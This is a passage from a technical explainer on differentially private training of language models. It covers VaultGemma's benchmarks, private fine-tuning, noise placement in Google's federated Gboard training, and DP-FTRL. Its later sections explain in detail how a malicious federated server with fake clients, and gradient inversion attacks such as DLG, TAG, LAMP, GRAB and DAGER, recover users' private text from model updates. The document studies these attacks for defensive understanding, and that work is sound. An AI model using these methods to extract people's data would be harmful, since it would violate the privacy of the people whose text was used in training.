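|---|---|---|---|---|
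| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

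Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That slightly overstates the performance of VaultGemma, its privately trained model, which scores below GPT-2 on three of the six shared benchmarks and barely above chance on the hard science questions. The largest gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, which tests recall of individual facts. The noise may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe.

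Google also tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training text. It took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. A continuation counted as memorized if it differed from the original by at most 10%. VaultGemma repeated none of the samples, while every ordinary Gemma model repeated some.

The test shows that the final model rarely, if ever, reproduces ordinary training text when prompted with its beginning. It is less informative about rare cases. If the samples had been drawn at random from all sequences, zero matches in a million would still be compatible with about 38,000 memorized sequences in the whole dataset. The test also would not detect a name or diagnosis that the model reproduces in different words, and it does not measure membership inference. Part of the difference may arise because VaultGemma is a weaker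 model. The formal guarantee covers all these attacks for a fact confined to one sequence. It is weaker for text that recurs, and the test provides evidence about such text.

Neither the test nor the reported ε applies to someone who saw the noisy gradients and knew which batches contained a particular sequence. The program drew each sequence about four times, so μ for that observer would be about 3.3 with σ = 0.614.

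As of December 2026, no open model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been trained privately from scratch. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, published in November 2026, still uses VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-parameter model optimally at ε ≈ 10 could take data from a billion people and about 10²³ operations.

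### Private fine-tuning of public models

Most private training of language models starts from a model that someone else has trained on public text without noise. DP-SGD then protects only the smaller private dataset used for fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this approach to a code-completion model. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a workflow for companies adapting Gemma models to their own data.

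The noise reduces accuracy less in fine-tuning than in pretraining because the model has already learned grammar, common facts and how to follow a topic. The private data only have to supply what is different about the new task, such as its format and style, and nearly every example pushes the model in that same direction. Fine-tuning also needs fewer steps, which lowers the limit √T/(Nμ) on the noise. This helps explain why Li and colleagues got good results from GPT-2 with private datasets far too small for pretraining.

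Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how much the noise reduces the accuracy of factual text. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 science articles and 124 articles on AI that were written after GPT-J's training data ended. They then asked the model to write an article for each title. FactScore, an automatic method, split each generated article into single claims and used another language model to check them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims.

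| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuning without noise | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The private models lost only a few points, but fine-tuning had improved the ordinary model by only four or five. On the AI articles, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no gain. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the knowledge from GPT-J's original training. It therefore works well when the task depends mainly on that knowledge, and much less well when the model needs facts from the private data.

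Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini have objected that text on the public web may be private. People post personal details without expecting a company to train on them, and some post details about others without their consent. If the original model memorized such text, private fine-tuning does not remove it, and anyone who downloads the model can try to extract it. *VaultGemma* cites this objection as a reason for private pretraining and warns that calling a fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security.

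Even if this objection is right, the guarantee still covers the notes a hospital uses to privately fine-tune a public model. But if a patient's details also appear on a website in the pretraining data, that copy has no protection. Ramesh and colleagues also cite Tramèr and his co-authors for a second problem with overlap. If the pretraining data already contain the supposedly private benchmark, the fine-tuned model looks more accurate than it would be on data that really were private. To avoid this, Ramesh and colleagues chose articles newer than GPT-J.

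Starting from VaultGemma would extend the protection to pretraining text that few sequences repeat, at the price of a much weaker starting model.

### Rare facts and rare groups

Private pretraining reduced factual accuracy more than private fine-tuning did. In the same test, Ramesh and colleagues gave VaultGemma and several ordinary models the titles of the AI and science articles, along with 250 older Wikipedia articles.

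| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B had twice as many parameters as VaultGemma but the same mix of training data, so newer data cannot explain its lead. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which predates those articles.

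FactScore is an imperfect measure. Five graduate students who checked a sample of the GPT-J articles often disagreed with it about which claims were supported. But their ratings showed a larger effect of privacy than the automatic scores did. In articles with a high FactScore, they judged 54% of the ordinary model's claims supported, compared with 32% for the private model at ε = 16.

The private models filled gaps in what they had learned with false statements, and their writing sounded just as confident. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spread the models' predictions over more possible next tokens, and on unfamiliar topics it also changed which tokens ranked highest. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not reveal the problem. The private GPT-J often had better perplexity than the ordinary GPT-J on articles where the private model got more facts wrong.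 Earlier studies that measured only perplexity may therefore have underestimated how much private training reduces accuracy.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total, and at ε = 13 and below it learned none. A network with random starting parameters did worse and learned nothing at the stricter settings. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency and 580 fact sentences per pass, so these thresholds should not be applied to large training runs.

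A rough calculation for VaultGemma suggests how often a fact must appear for a large run to learn it. If the fact's gradient keeps the same direction throughout training, a single sequence, drawn four times, adds at most about 4C in that direction, while the noise from 100,000 steps has a standard deviation of 0.614C × √100,000 ≈ 194C. The fact would have to appear in about 50 sequences to equal the noise. The real number is probably much higher, because the gradient of a 1,024-token sequence also reflects the rest of its text. The privacy guarantee is meant to hide rare facts, and DP-SGD does not distinguish an obscure fact about chemistry from a private fact about a patient.

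The same calculation applies to groups of people. If few examples come from speakers of a dialect or patients with a rare disease, the pattern they share adds little to the sum of gradients, but the noise is just as large. The bias from clipping can add to the disadvantage. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported in 2019 that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. A small average drop in accuracy can therefore hide a large drop for a minority, and the benchmark scores published for VaultGemma are not broken down by group.

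### A lower limit on the noise

To preserve accuracy and save computing power, engineers would like to add less noise and rely on random batches for privacy. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a limit on how well this can work. They consider one pass over shuffled data, divided into M batches. The record to be protected has a gradient of the maximum length, C. The observer sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the other clipped gradients in each batch.

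Under these assumptions, at least one of two things must be true. Either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the observer can detect the record with false-alarm and miss rates that add up to no more than about

½ · (1 + 1/√(4π ln M)).

An observer who learned nothing would have two error rates that add up to 1. For M = 390, the threshold is σ = 0.29, and below it the two rates add up to at most 0.56.

As in the earlier example of shuffled batches, the attack in the proof looks for one unusually large value. The observer has M normal measurements, one for each batch, scaled so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. They are all centred on 0, except that if the record is present, the measurement for its batch is centred on 1/σ. The observer guesses that the record is present if the largest measurement exceeds 1/σ. When the record is present, the measurement for its batch exceeds this threshold half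 the time. The largest of M pure noise values is usually below √(2 ln M), so false alarms are rare if 1/σ is at least that large.

The threshold decreases very slowly as M grows. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and still 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images. Poisson sampling has the same threshold, but below it the guaranteed leakage is about a third smaller, because the program never draws the record in about 37% of runs.

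To measure the effect on accuracy, Ertan and van Dijk trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10 with σ exactly at the threshold. These are the results for shuffled batches after 25 passes:

| Batch size | σ | σ/L | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.00064 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.00011 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

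Adding noise during training reduced a language model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 91.4% to 82.6%. The model had 136 million parameters and was trained in batches of 128. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that DP-SGD cannot provide both strong privacy against a worst-case observer and high accuracy.

Their theorem supports only part of this conclusion. It limits σ, but accuracy depends mainly on σ/L, which determines the noise in the average gradient. Training with batches of 512 used a larger σ than training with batches of 128 but was still much more accurate, because the noise in the average was 3.5 times smaller. Batches of 4,096 had the least noise but allowed only about 300 steps. Ertan and van Dijk also chose the learning rates in training without noise and kept them when they added it. McKenna and colleagues found that noisy training works best with somewhat lower rates,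 so better tuning might recover some of the lost accuracy.

The threshold is also too low to affect most private training. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is nearly three times the threshold of 0.22 for its number of batches per pass. Privacy is already very weak at the threshold. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, Ertan and van Dijk used an accountant for shuffled data to calculate that ε there is at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. Anyone aiming for ε below 10 in such a run therefore needs more noise than the theorem requires. The theorem alone implies only that ε is at least about 1 when σ is below the threshold, and Ponomareva and colleagues would still call that level of privacy strong.

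Ertan and van Dijk say that their result does not make private learning infeasible and that the limit comes from the observer they assume. Someone who sees only the final model, or does not know the other gradients, cannot carry out the attack in the proof. A server that receives clients' noisy updates is closer to the assumed observer, and it may not have to search for the right batch.

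## Who adds the noise when many parties train together

In basic DP-SGD, one trusted program adds the noise. In federated learning, either the server or the clients can add it. A privacy accountant may compute the same ε in both cases, even if the server sees every client's exact update when it adds the noise itself.

### Clipping a person's whole update

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, suggests words with small language models that Google trains on what people type. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe the training. Each round runs as follows:

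1. The server sends the current parameters to at least 6,500 phones.
2. Each phone runs ordinary gradient descent on its own text and computes its update Δ, the total change in the parameters.
3. The phone clips Δ to length C, as DP-SGD does with a single gradient.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise, divides by the number of phones and changes the model accordingly.

The phone clips its update once, after all its local steps, so everything its owner has typed can change the sum by at most C. The unit of privacy is therefore the device, and the guarantee compares the real run with one in which that phone sends only zeros. By group privacy, someone who takes part with two phones gets a weaker guarantee. The phone doesn't need a separate gradient for each message, so it avoids the memory problem that ghost clipping solves.

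The drawback is that each record is now a device rather than a text. Xu and colleagues estimate that 16.6 million devices were available for Brazilian Portuguese but only about 0.8 million for Portuguese in Portugal. The model for Portugal had the weakest privacy guarantee of all their models.

### Central noise: trusting the server

Suppose 10,000 clients take part in one round, and the noise multiplier on the sum is σ = 1. In the central arrangement, which Gboard used, the clients clip their updates to norm C and send them without noise. The server sums them and adds noise of standard deviation C to each coordinate. Against anyone who sees only the noisy sum, or the model computed from it, the privacy guarantee is ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

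This guarantee does not cover what the server sees. Clipping shortens an update but keeps its direction, so the server receives almost everything that an unprotected update would reveal. The client has to trust the company that runs the server to add the noise correctly, not to inspect or keep the updates, and to keep intruders out.

### Local noise: trusting only one's own device

In the local arrangement, each client adds noise of standard deviation C to its own update before sending it. The server receives each update with a noise multiplier of 1, so ε ≈ 4.4 now holds against the server and anyone who intercepts the message. The client has to trust only the software on its own device, though the company that runs the server may also have written that software.

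The noise from 10,000 clients adds up to a standard deviation of √10,000 · C = 100C, which is 100 times the central noise. In the average update, the noise per coordinate is 0.01C, compared with 0.0001C when the noise is added centrally. Reducing it to 0.0001C would take 100 million clients in every round.

The usual definition of local privacy is stricter still. It limits how well the server can tell apart any two updates a client might have sent, and these can be 2C apart. Under that definition, σ = 1 gives μ = 2 and an ε of about 10.

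### Distributed noise: trusting the other clients

In the distributed arrangement, each client adds noise of standard deviation 0.01C. The variances add up to 10,000 × (0.01C)² = C², so the sum has as much noise as in the central arrangement. The clients then have to prevent the server from seeing their individual messages.

The clients can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of their messages. They agree on random masks that add up to zero, and each client adds its mask to its message. For example, suppose three clients have the messages 12, 30 and 7, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. If their masks are 55, 71 and 74, which add up to 200 and so wrap to 0, the server receives 67, 1 and 81. Each of these numbers looks random on its own, but their sum is 149, which wraps to 49, the sum of the three messages.

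The masks require whole numbers in a fixed range, so clients cannot use ordinary Gaussian noise. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021), each client clips its update, scales it up, and rotates it randomly so that no coordinate is likely to be very large. The client then rounds each coordinate at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise, and adds whole-number noise from a discrete version of the Gaussian distribution. The server reverses the scaling and rotation on the sum of the clients' updates.

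The privacy analysis includes two small corrections, because rounding can lengthen an update slightly and a sum of discrete normal variables is only approximately another discrete normal variable. Models trained with 16 bits per coordinate were nearly as accurate as those trained with central noise.

The table compares the arrangements for one training round with 10,000 clients and δ = 10⁻⁵. The local row uses σ = 1 for each client, and the other rows use σ = 1 for the sum. Outsiders see only the noisy sum or the model.

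| Arrangement | Noise from each client | Noise on the sum | ε against outsiders | ε against the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | C | 4.4 | no guarantee |
| Local | C | 100C | 0.03 | 4.4 |
| Distributed | 0.01C | C | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Distributed, but the server sees single updates | 0.01C | C | 4.4 | about 5,400 |

### When secure aggregation fails

If the server sees one client's message by itself, the noise multiplier is 0.01, so the signal along the direction of the client's update can be 100 times the standard deviation of the noise. This gives μ = 100 and an ε of about 5,400, which is practically no protection.

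Partial failures weaken privacy less. If half the clients drop out, the noise multiplier on the sum falls from 1 to 0.71, and ε rises from 4.4 to about 6.6. If only 100 of the 10,000 clients add their noise, the multiplier is 0.1 and ε is about 92. Each client therefore has to trust that enough of the others are real and follow the protocol.

A dishonest server can violate this assumption without breaking any cryptography. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues describe a server that selects one real client and fills the rest of the round with fake clients that send zeros. Secure aggregation works as designed, but the sum is just the real client's update with its own small share of noise. The server also alters the model's parameters to make the update more revealing. The attack recovered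 both images and text.

The attack requires a server that can create clients and choose who takes part. Boenisch and colleagues point out that researchers at Google had already put 189 fake devices into Gboard's training system for a study. A server could also attack in a few rounds and behave normally in the rest, which would make the attack hard to detect. They conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise locally.

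Google first deployed distributed noise for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, assume that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. They acknowledge that a malicious server could get around the privacy guarantee by using fake clients or by interfering when clients exchange cryptographic keys.

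The guarantee was weak even against a server that follows the protocol, with ε in the hundreds, because Google chose a noise level that preserved the model's quality. The noise still cut memorization by more than half in a standard test with planted text. That test examines the finished model, so it doesn't show what a server could learn from a single update.

### Why phones cannot be sampled at random

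Phones don't meet Poisson sampling's requirement that each one join a round independently with a fixed probability q. To avoid draining batteries or using up mobile data, a phone takes part only while idle, charging and connected to an unmetered network. Many more phones meet these conditions at night than during the day, and phones that are plugged in more often also join more often. The server also has no exact count of the phones, so it cannot set q correctly.

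Researchers have proposed that each phone pick a random round to join, but the phones may then have to track the server's progress.

Without the benefit of sampling, a phone that joins k rounds of ordinary DP-SGD has μ = √k/σ. Google therefore limits k with a timer on each phone. After taking part, a phone must wait a fixed period before it can join again. This period was between one and six days in the runs that Xu and colleagues report. The timer also guarantees a minimum number of rounds between two contributions from the same phone.

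### Noise that cancels across steps

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DP-FTRL, a method that needs no random sampling. It is named after an older algorithm, "follow the regularized leader". DP-FTRL correlates the noise across steps so that much of it cancels, rather than drawing independent noise in every step.

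With a constant learning rate, the model after t steps depends on the sum of all t updates, so the noise in that sum determines how far the model drifts. Over 1,000 steps, independent noise grows to √1,000 ≈ 32 times its single-step size.

One simple way to reduce this is to subtract part of the previous step's noise. Wang, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise*, study noise of the form

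κ(Z_t − λZ_{t−1}),

where Z_t is fresh standard normal noise, κ sets its size, and λ is at least 0 and below 1. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary DP-SGD. With λ = 0.9, the total noise after 1,000 steps is

κ(Z₁₀₀₀ + 0.1 · (Z₁ + … + Z₉₉₉)),

which has a standard deviation of only 3.3κ.

This calculation ignores a loss of privacy. An observer can partly undo the cancellation by adding 0.9 times the previous reconstructed value to each noisy update. This leaves independent noise κZ_t in every step, but a phone's update now appears at full strength in its own round, at 0.9 in the next, at 0.81 in the one after, and so on. Together, these contributions have length C/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3C, so κ must be 2.3σ to give the same guarantee as independent noise of size σ. The final noise is then 7.6σ, about a quarter of the 32σ that independent noise gives.

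The calculation assumes that the phone takes part once. If it takes part in four rounds that are far apart, the traces hardly overlap and their combined length is twice that of one trace. If the four rounds were consecutive, the traces would overlap heavily and their combined length would be 3.8 times that of one. The combined length therefore depends heavily on the minimum separation that the timer enforces.

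DP-FTRL originally arranged the noise in a binary tree. The program keeps noisy sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, doubling each time, and builds each running sum from the fewest possible blocks. With 1,024 steps, no running sum needs more than ten blocks. Kairouz and colleagues found that DP-FTRL gave better models than unsampled DP-SGD at every privacy level they tried, and better than sampled DP-SGD when ε was moderate or large. They later corrected an error in the privacy analysis, which had left out the possibility that a client taking part in several passes contributes more than once to the same block.

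Both schemes are examples of matrix mechanisms. Let X be a matrix with one row for the summed updates of each step, and let A be the matrix that turns these rows into running sums. The designer splits A into a product A = BC, where C is now a matrix rather than the clipping norm. The program adds independent noise Z to CX and multiplies the result by B:

B(CX + Z) = A(X + C⁻¹Z).

The updates therefore receive the correlated noise C⁻¹Z. In the example with λ = 0.9, each column of C contains the decaying values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The column's length as a vector determines the privacy guarantee, and B determines the noise on the running sums, so a computer can search for the C that gives the best compromise between privacy and noise.

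McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, build the trace from four decaying series. To generate the noise, the server stores only four model-sized vectors, while an earlier optimized mechanism typically needed hundreds. Their mechanism is also more robust when engineers misjudge the number of rounds or the separation between contributions. For Gboard's Indonesian model, it reduced ε from 9.29 with the tree mechanism to 3.93, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, with no loss of accuracy.

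### Google's keyboard models

In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported more than twenty Gboard models with ε between 4.49 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They trained these models with a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round, starting from models pretrained on public web text. McMahan and colleagues later launched models with ε ranging from 1.23 for Brazilian Portuguese to 11.58 for Mexican Spanish. By May 2025, Google had replaced every Gboard language model trained by federated learning with a differentially private one.

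All these guarantees are for central differential privacy, so they depend on Google adding the noise correctly. For two of the 2023 models, Google also used secure aggregation, which prevented the server from seeing individual updates. But the server still received the exact sum and added the noise afterwards, so the reported ε did not limit what the server itself could learn. If 6,500 phones had split this noise equally, each would have added noise with a multiplier of only 7/√6,500 ≈ 0.09.

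Google has since built a system that addresses the need to trust the server in a different way. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how it uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas on a server's processor. They keep data hidden from the server's owner and can prove which program is running. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that developers turned to this hardware because cryptographic methods for distributed noise are fragile and costly to run. Training now works as follows:

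1. The phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process its data.
2. It encrypts its training data and uploads them, tied to those programs.
3. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs.
4. The training program computes and clips the updates and adds the noise inside the protected hardware.
5. Only the noisy results leave it.

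The noise is still added centrally, but anyone can inspect the program that adds it, and Google's staff cannot read what phones upload. Phone owners now have to trust protected hardware from AMD and Intel and rely on outside experts to check the published code. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations. A breach could also expose more than before, because phones now upload their training data instead of model updates.

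Google states the new guarantee as a concentrated differential privacy value, ρ, which equals μ²/2 for Gaussian noise. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model with ρ = 0.215 (ε ≈ 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰) worked as well for typing as the production model, which had ρ = 0.641 (ε ≈ 7.5 at the same δ). Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

Much of the improvement comes from collecting the data before training starts, which lets the program use every phone's data equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system used some phones eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The new one used each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For ρ = 0.232, this reduced the required noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16.

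The new system also includes more people. When Google trained a Japanese model on the old system, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed in 38 days. Most of the others never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used the data from every phone.

So far, Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters. Random sampling also doesn't strengthen the system's privacy guarantees, because the operator can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads, or having the program request more than it uses, so that the operator can't tell which ones it used.

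## How text is recovered from an unprotected gradient

When a federated server adds the noise itself, it receives each client's update without noise. Anyone who controls the server also has the model's parameters, so they can compute the gradient of any text and compare it with the one the client sent.

The comparison shows whether a guess is right, but there are too many possible texts to guess at random. BERT, the model used in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁴ different texts of ten tokens. Attacks succeed because the gradient also contains information that helps narrow down which texts to try.

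### Why a gradient carries its input

The most direct leak is in the embedding layer, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up only the rows for tokens in the text. Changing any other row would not affect the loss, so the gradient for that row is exactly zero. If a sentence has ten different tokens, the attacker finds ten non-zero rows and reads off the words. (This does not work so simply if the model also uses the table to predict output tokens, because every prediction then involves the whole vocabulary.)

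*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) calls this leak "shallow" because it reveals the words without their order. For a single text, the order can also leak through a second table, which has one vector for each position. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) explains that clients can prevent both leaks by freezing the two tables during training, without making the model less useful.

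Freezing the embeddings leaves the linear layers exposed. The gradient for such a layer is the matrix that ghost clipping avoids storing, Σ b_j a_jᵀ, where a_j is the layer's input at token j and b_j is the error signal at its output. With one token, every row is a multiple of the input. If a = (1, 0, 2) and b = (3, −1), the rows are (3, 0, 6) and (−1, 0, −2). Someone who does not know b can still recover the direction of a from these rows. With several tokens, each row is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with unknown weights. In the first attention layer, those inputs are the token embeddings, usually with position information added.

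### Gradient matching

The older family of attacks treats the text as the unknown and searches for one that produces the observed gradient. Zhu and colleagues introduced the approach in 2019 with an attack called Deep Leakage from Gradients, or DLG:

1. Fill each position of a dummy text with a random vector instead of a token embedding, and choose a random label.
2. Compute the gradient that the dummy text and label would produce.
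3. Measure the squared distance between this gradient and the observed one.
4. Adjust the dummy vectors and the label to reduce the distance, and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, replace each vector with the nearest token embedding.

DLG keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the text, the reverse of training. Because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed gradually, it adjusts vectors that represent them.

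Zhu and colleagues tried DLG on three sentences from a conference website, using a BERT model with random weights. After 20 rounds, one dummy text contained the words "annual conference", and after 30 it matched the original sentence apart from the capital letters. Three sentences are too few to estimate a recovery rate, and most private training starts from a pretrained model rather than random weights.

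*TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the attack to pretrained models. Most entries in such a model's gradient are close to zero, so the few large ones dominate a squared distance. TAG adds the sum of the absolute differences, which gives small entries more influence, and weights this term more heavily in the early layers, which are closest to the text. The attack recovered an average of 29% of tokens from the smallest BERT variant tested and 50% from the largest. The paper's headline figure of 88.9% is for one sentence, in which TAG found eight of nine tokens. In a test with one small model, recovery fell from 34% for sentences of about ten words to 23% for texts of about 50 words.

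DLG and TAG are much better at finding words than at ordering them, because a token's identity affects its input vector far more than its position does. In 2022, Balunović and others addressed this with LAMP, which alternates between matching gradients and randomly rearranging the recovered tokens. It scores each candidate by the distance between gradients and the text's fluency, measured with GPT-2.

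In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) compared TAG and LAMP on BERT, using single sentences from CoLA, a collection of short examples from linguistics. TAG scored 79 on ROUGE-1 and 10 on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent tokens, while LAMP scored 90 and 52. TAG did better here than in its own paper, which used fewer optimization steps. With eight sentences in the batch, LAMP's scores fell to 53 on ROUGE-1 and 13 on ROUGE-2.

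These attacks also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. LAMP assumes that the attacker knows every text's label and exact length. The published code for DLG, TAG and LAMP also turns off dropout, a common training technique that randomly disables some of the network's units at each step. With dropout on, the client's gradient depends on which units were disabled, which the attacker does not know.

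Feng and colleagues designed their attack, GRAB, to work without this help. It treats the pattern of disabled units as another unknown and adjusts it together with the dummy text and the labels. It orders the tokens with beam search, which goes through the positions one by one and keeps several of the best candidates at each. The search can also place padding tokens, which mark the end of a shorter text, so the attacker needs to know only the length of the longest text in the batch.

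In tests on a large BERT model with dropout on and embeddings frozen, estimating which units dropout had disabled raised the ROUGE-1 score from 65 to 85. On the standard BERT model, the GRAB attack reached a ROUGE-1 score of 88 for single CoLA sentences and 55 for batches of 32. The score for those batches was 54 when the attacker did not know the labels or the length of each sentence, so knowing them made little difference. Increasing dropout did not provide a workable defence, because the model became useless before the attack stopped working.

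Training averages the gradients of all the texts in a batch, and matching has to separate them by trial and error. Recovery therefore gets steadily worse as batches grow.

### The subspace method

DAGER, the attack by Petrov and colleagues, tests individual tokens against the gradient and can recover whole batches exactly. It works because every row of a linear layer's gradient is a mixture of the layer's inputs.

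Suppose a model has three-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the private text is "patient sleeps". The embeddings of the two words are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their error signals are (2, −1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The attacker sees only the rows of the gradient:

2 · (1, 0, 1) + 1 · (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3)

−1 · (1, 0, 1) + 3 · (0, 1, 1) = (−1, 3, 2)

1 · (1, 0, 1) + 1 · (0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 2)

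In every row, the third number is the sum of the first two. The rows therefore lie in a plane, and the attacker checks which tokens lie in it too:

| Token | Embedding | Distance from the plane |
|---|---|---|
| patient | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| sleeps | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| doctor | (1, 1, 0) | 1.15 |
| runs | (2, 0, 1) | 0.58 |

The attacker finds both tokens without knowing the error signals. But if the text had a third token outside this plane, the rows would span the whole three-dimensional space, and every token in the vocabulary would pass the test.

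The method therefore works only if the batch has fewer tokens, across all its texts, than the layer has dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 and the standard BERT have 768 dimensions, and LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096. Below that limit, a wrong token has practically no chance of lying in the span of the gradient, just as a random point in a room almost never lies exactly on a given sheet of paper. Computers round numbers, so DAGER accepts any token whose distance from the span is below a small threshold.

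GPT-2 adds position information to each embedding, so the attacker can test every token at every position. This reveals which tokens occur at each position, but not which of them belong to the same text. To group them by text, DAGER uses the second attention layer, whose inputs combine information from several tokens.

In a decoder model, such as GPT-2 or LLaMA, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, so the attacker can run a possible beginning, such as "the patient", through the first block of the network and check whether the result lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. If it does, the attacker tries each possible third token, and so on. For eight texts of 20 tokens, with eight candidates at each position, this takes about 8 × 8 × 20 = 1,280 tests, whereas there are 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible combinations of the candidates.

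Encoder models such as BERT are harder to attack because each position uses information from the whole text, so the attacker has to test complete texts instead of checking the beginning first. DAGER tries at most ten million of them and returns the closest matches. A batch of one text is still easy to recover, since each position has only one candidate token.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores from the tests by Petrov and colleagues. Rotten Tomatoes is a set of film-review sentences that typically have 14 to 27 words, while CoLA sentences typically have 5 to 9.

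| Model and data | Attack | Batch of 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | LAMP | 73 | 13 | 9 | – | – | – |
| GPT-2, CoLA | DAGER | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | DAGER | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 3 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes | DAGER | – | – | – | 100 | 98 | 99.7 |
| BERT, CoLA | DAGER | 100 | 94 | 68 | – | – | – |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | DAGER | 100 | 67 | 37 | – | – | – |

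On GPT-2, DAGER recovers text almost perfectly until the batch exceeds 768 tokens, and then recovery drops sharply. A batch of 64 sentences of about 20 words is well over that limit. LLaMA-2's limit is more than five times as high, so DAGER can recover text from batches that are too large for the attack to work on GPT-2. DAGER took more than two hours for a batch of 128 on LLaMA-2, but for small batches it was much faster than LAMP. For 100 batches of eight film-review sentences on GPT-2, DAGER needed 3.5 hours and LAMP about 50.

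DAGER can recover a long text if it is the only text in the batch. In an experiment with single legal texts cut to 512 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2's gradient, while LAMP scored 10 on ROUGE-1.

Taking several training steps before sending an update also gives little protection. Petrov and colleagues simulated a client that went through 16 film-review sentences ten times, four sentences per step, and sent only the total change in the parameters. DAGER still scored 95. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score to 84, because larger steps change the model more during training.

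### Larger batches and longer texts

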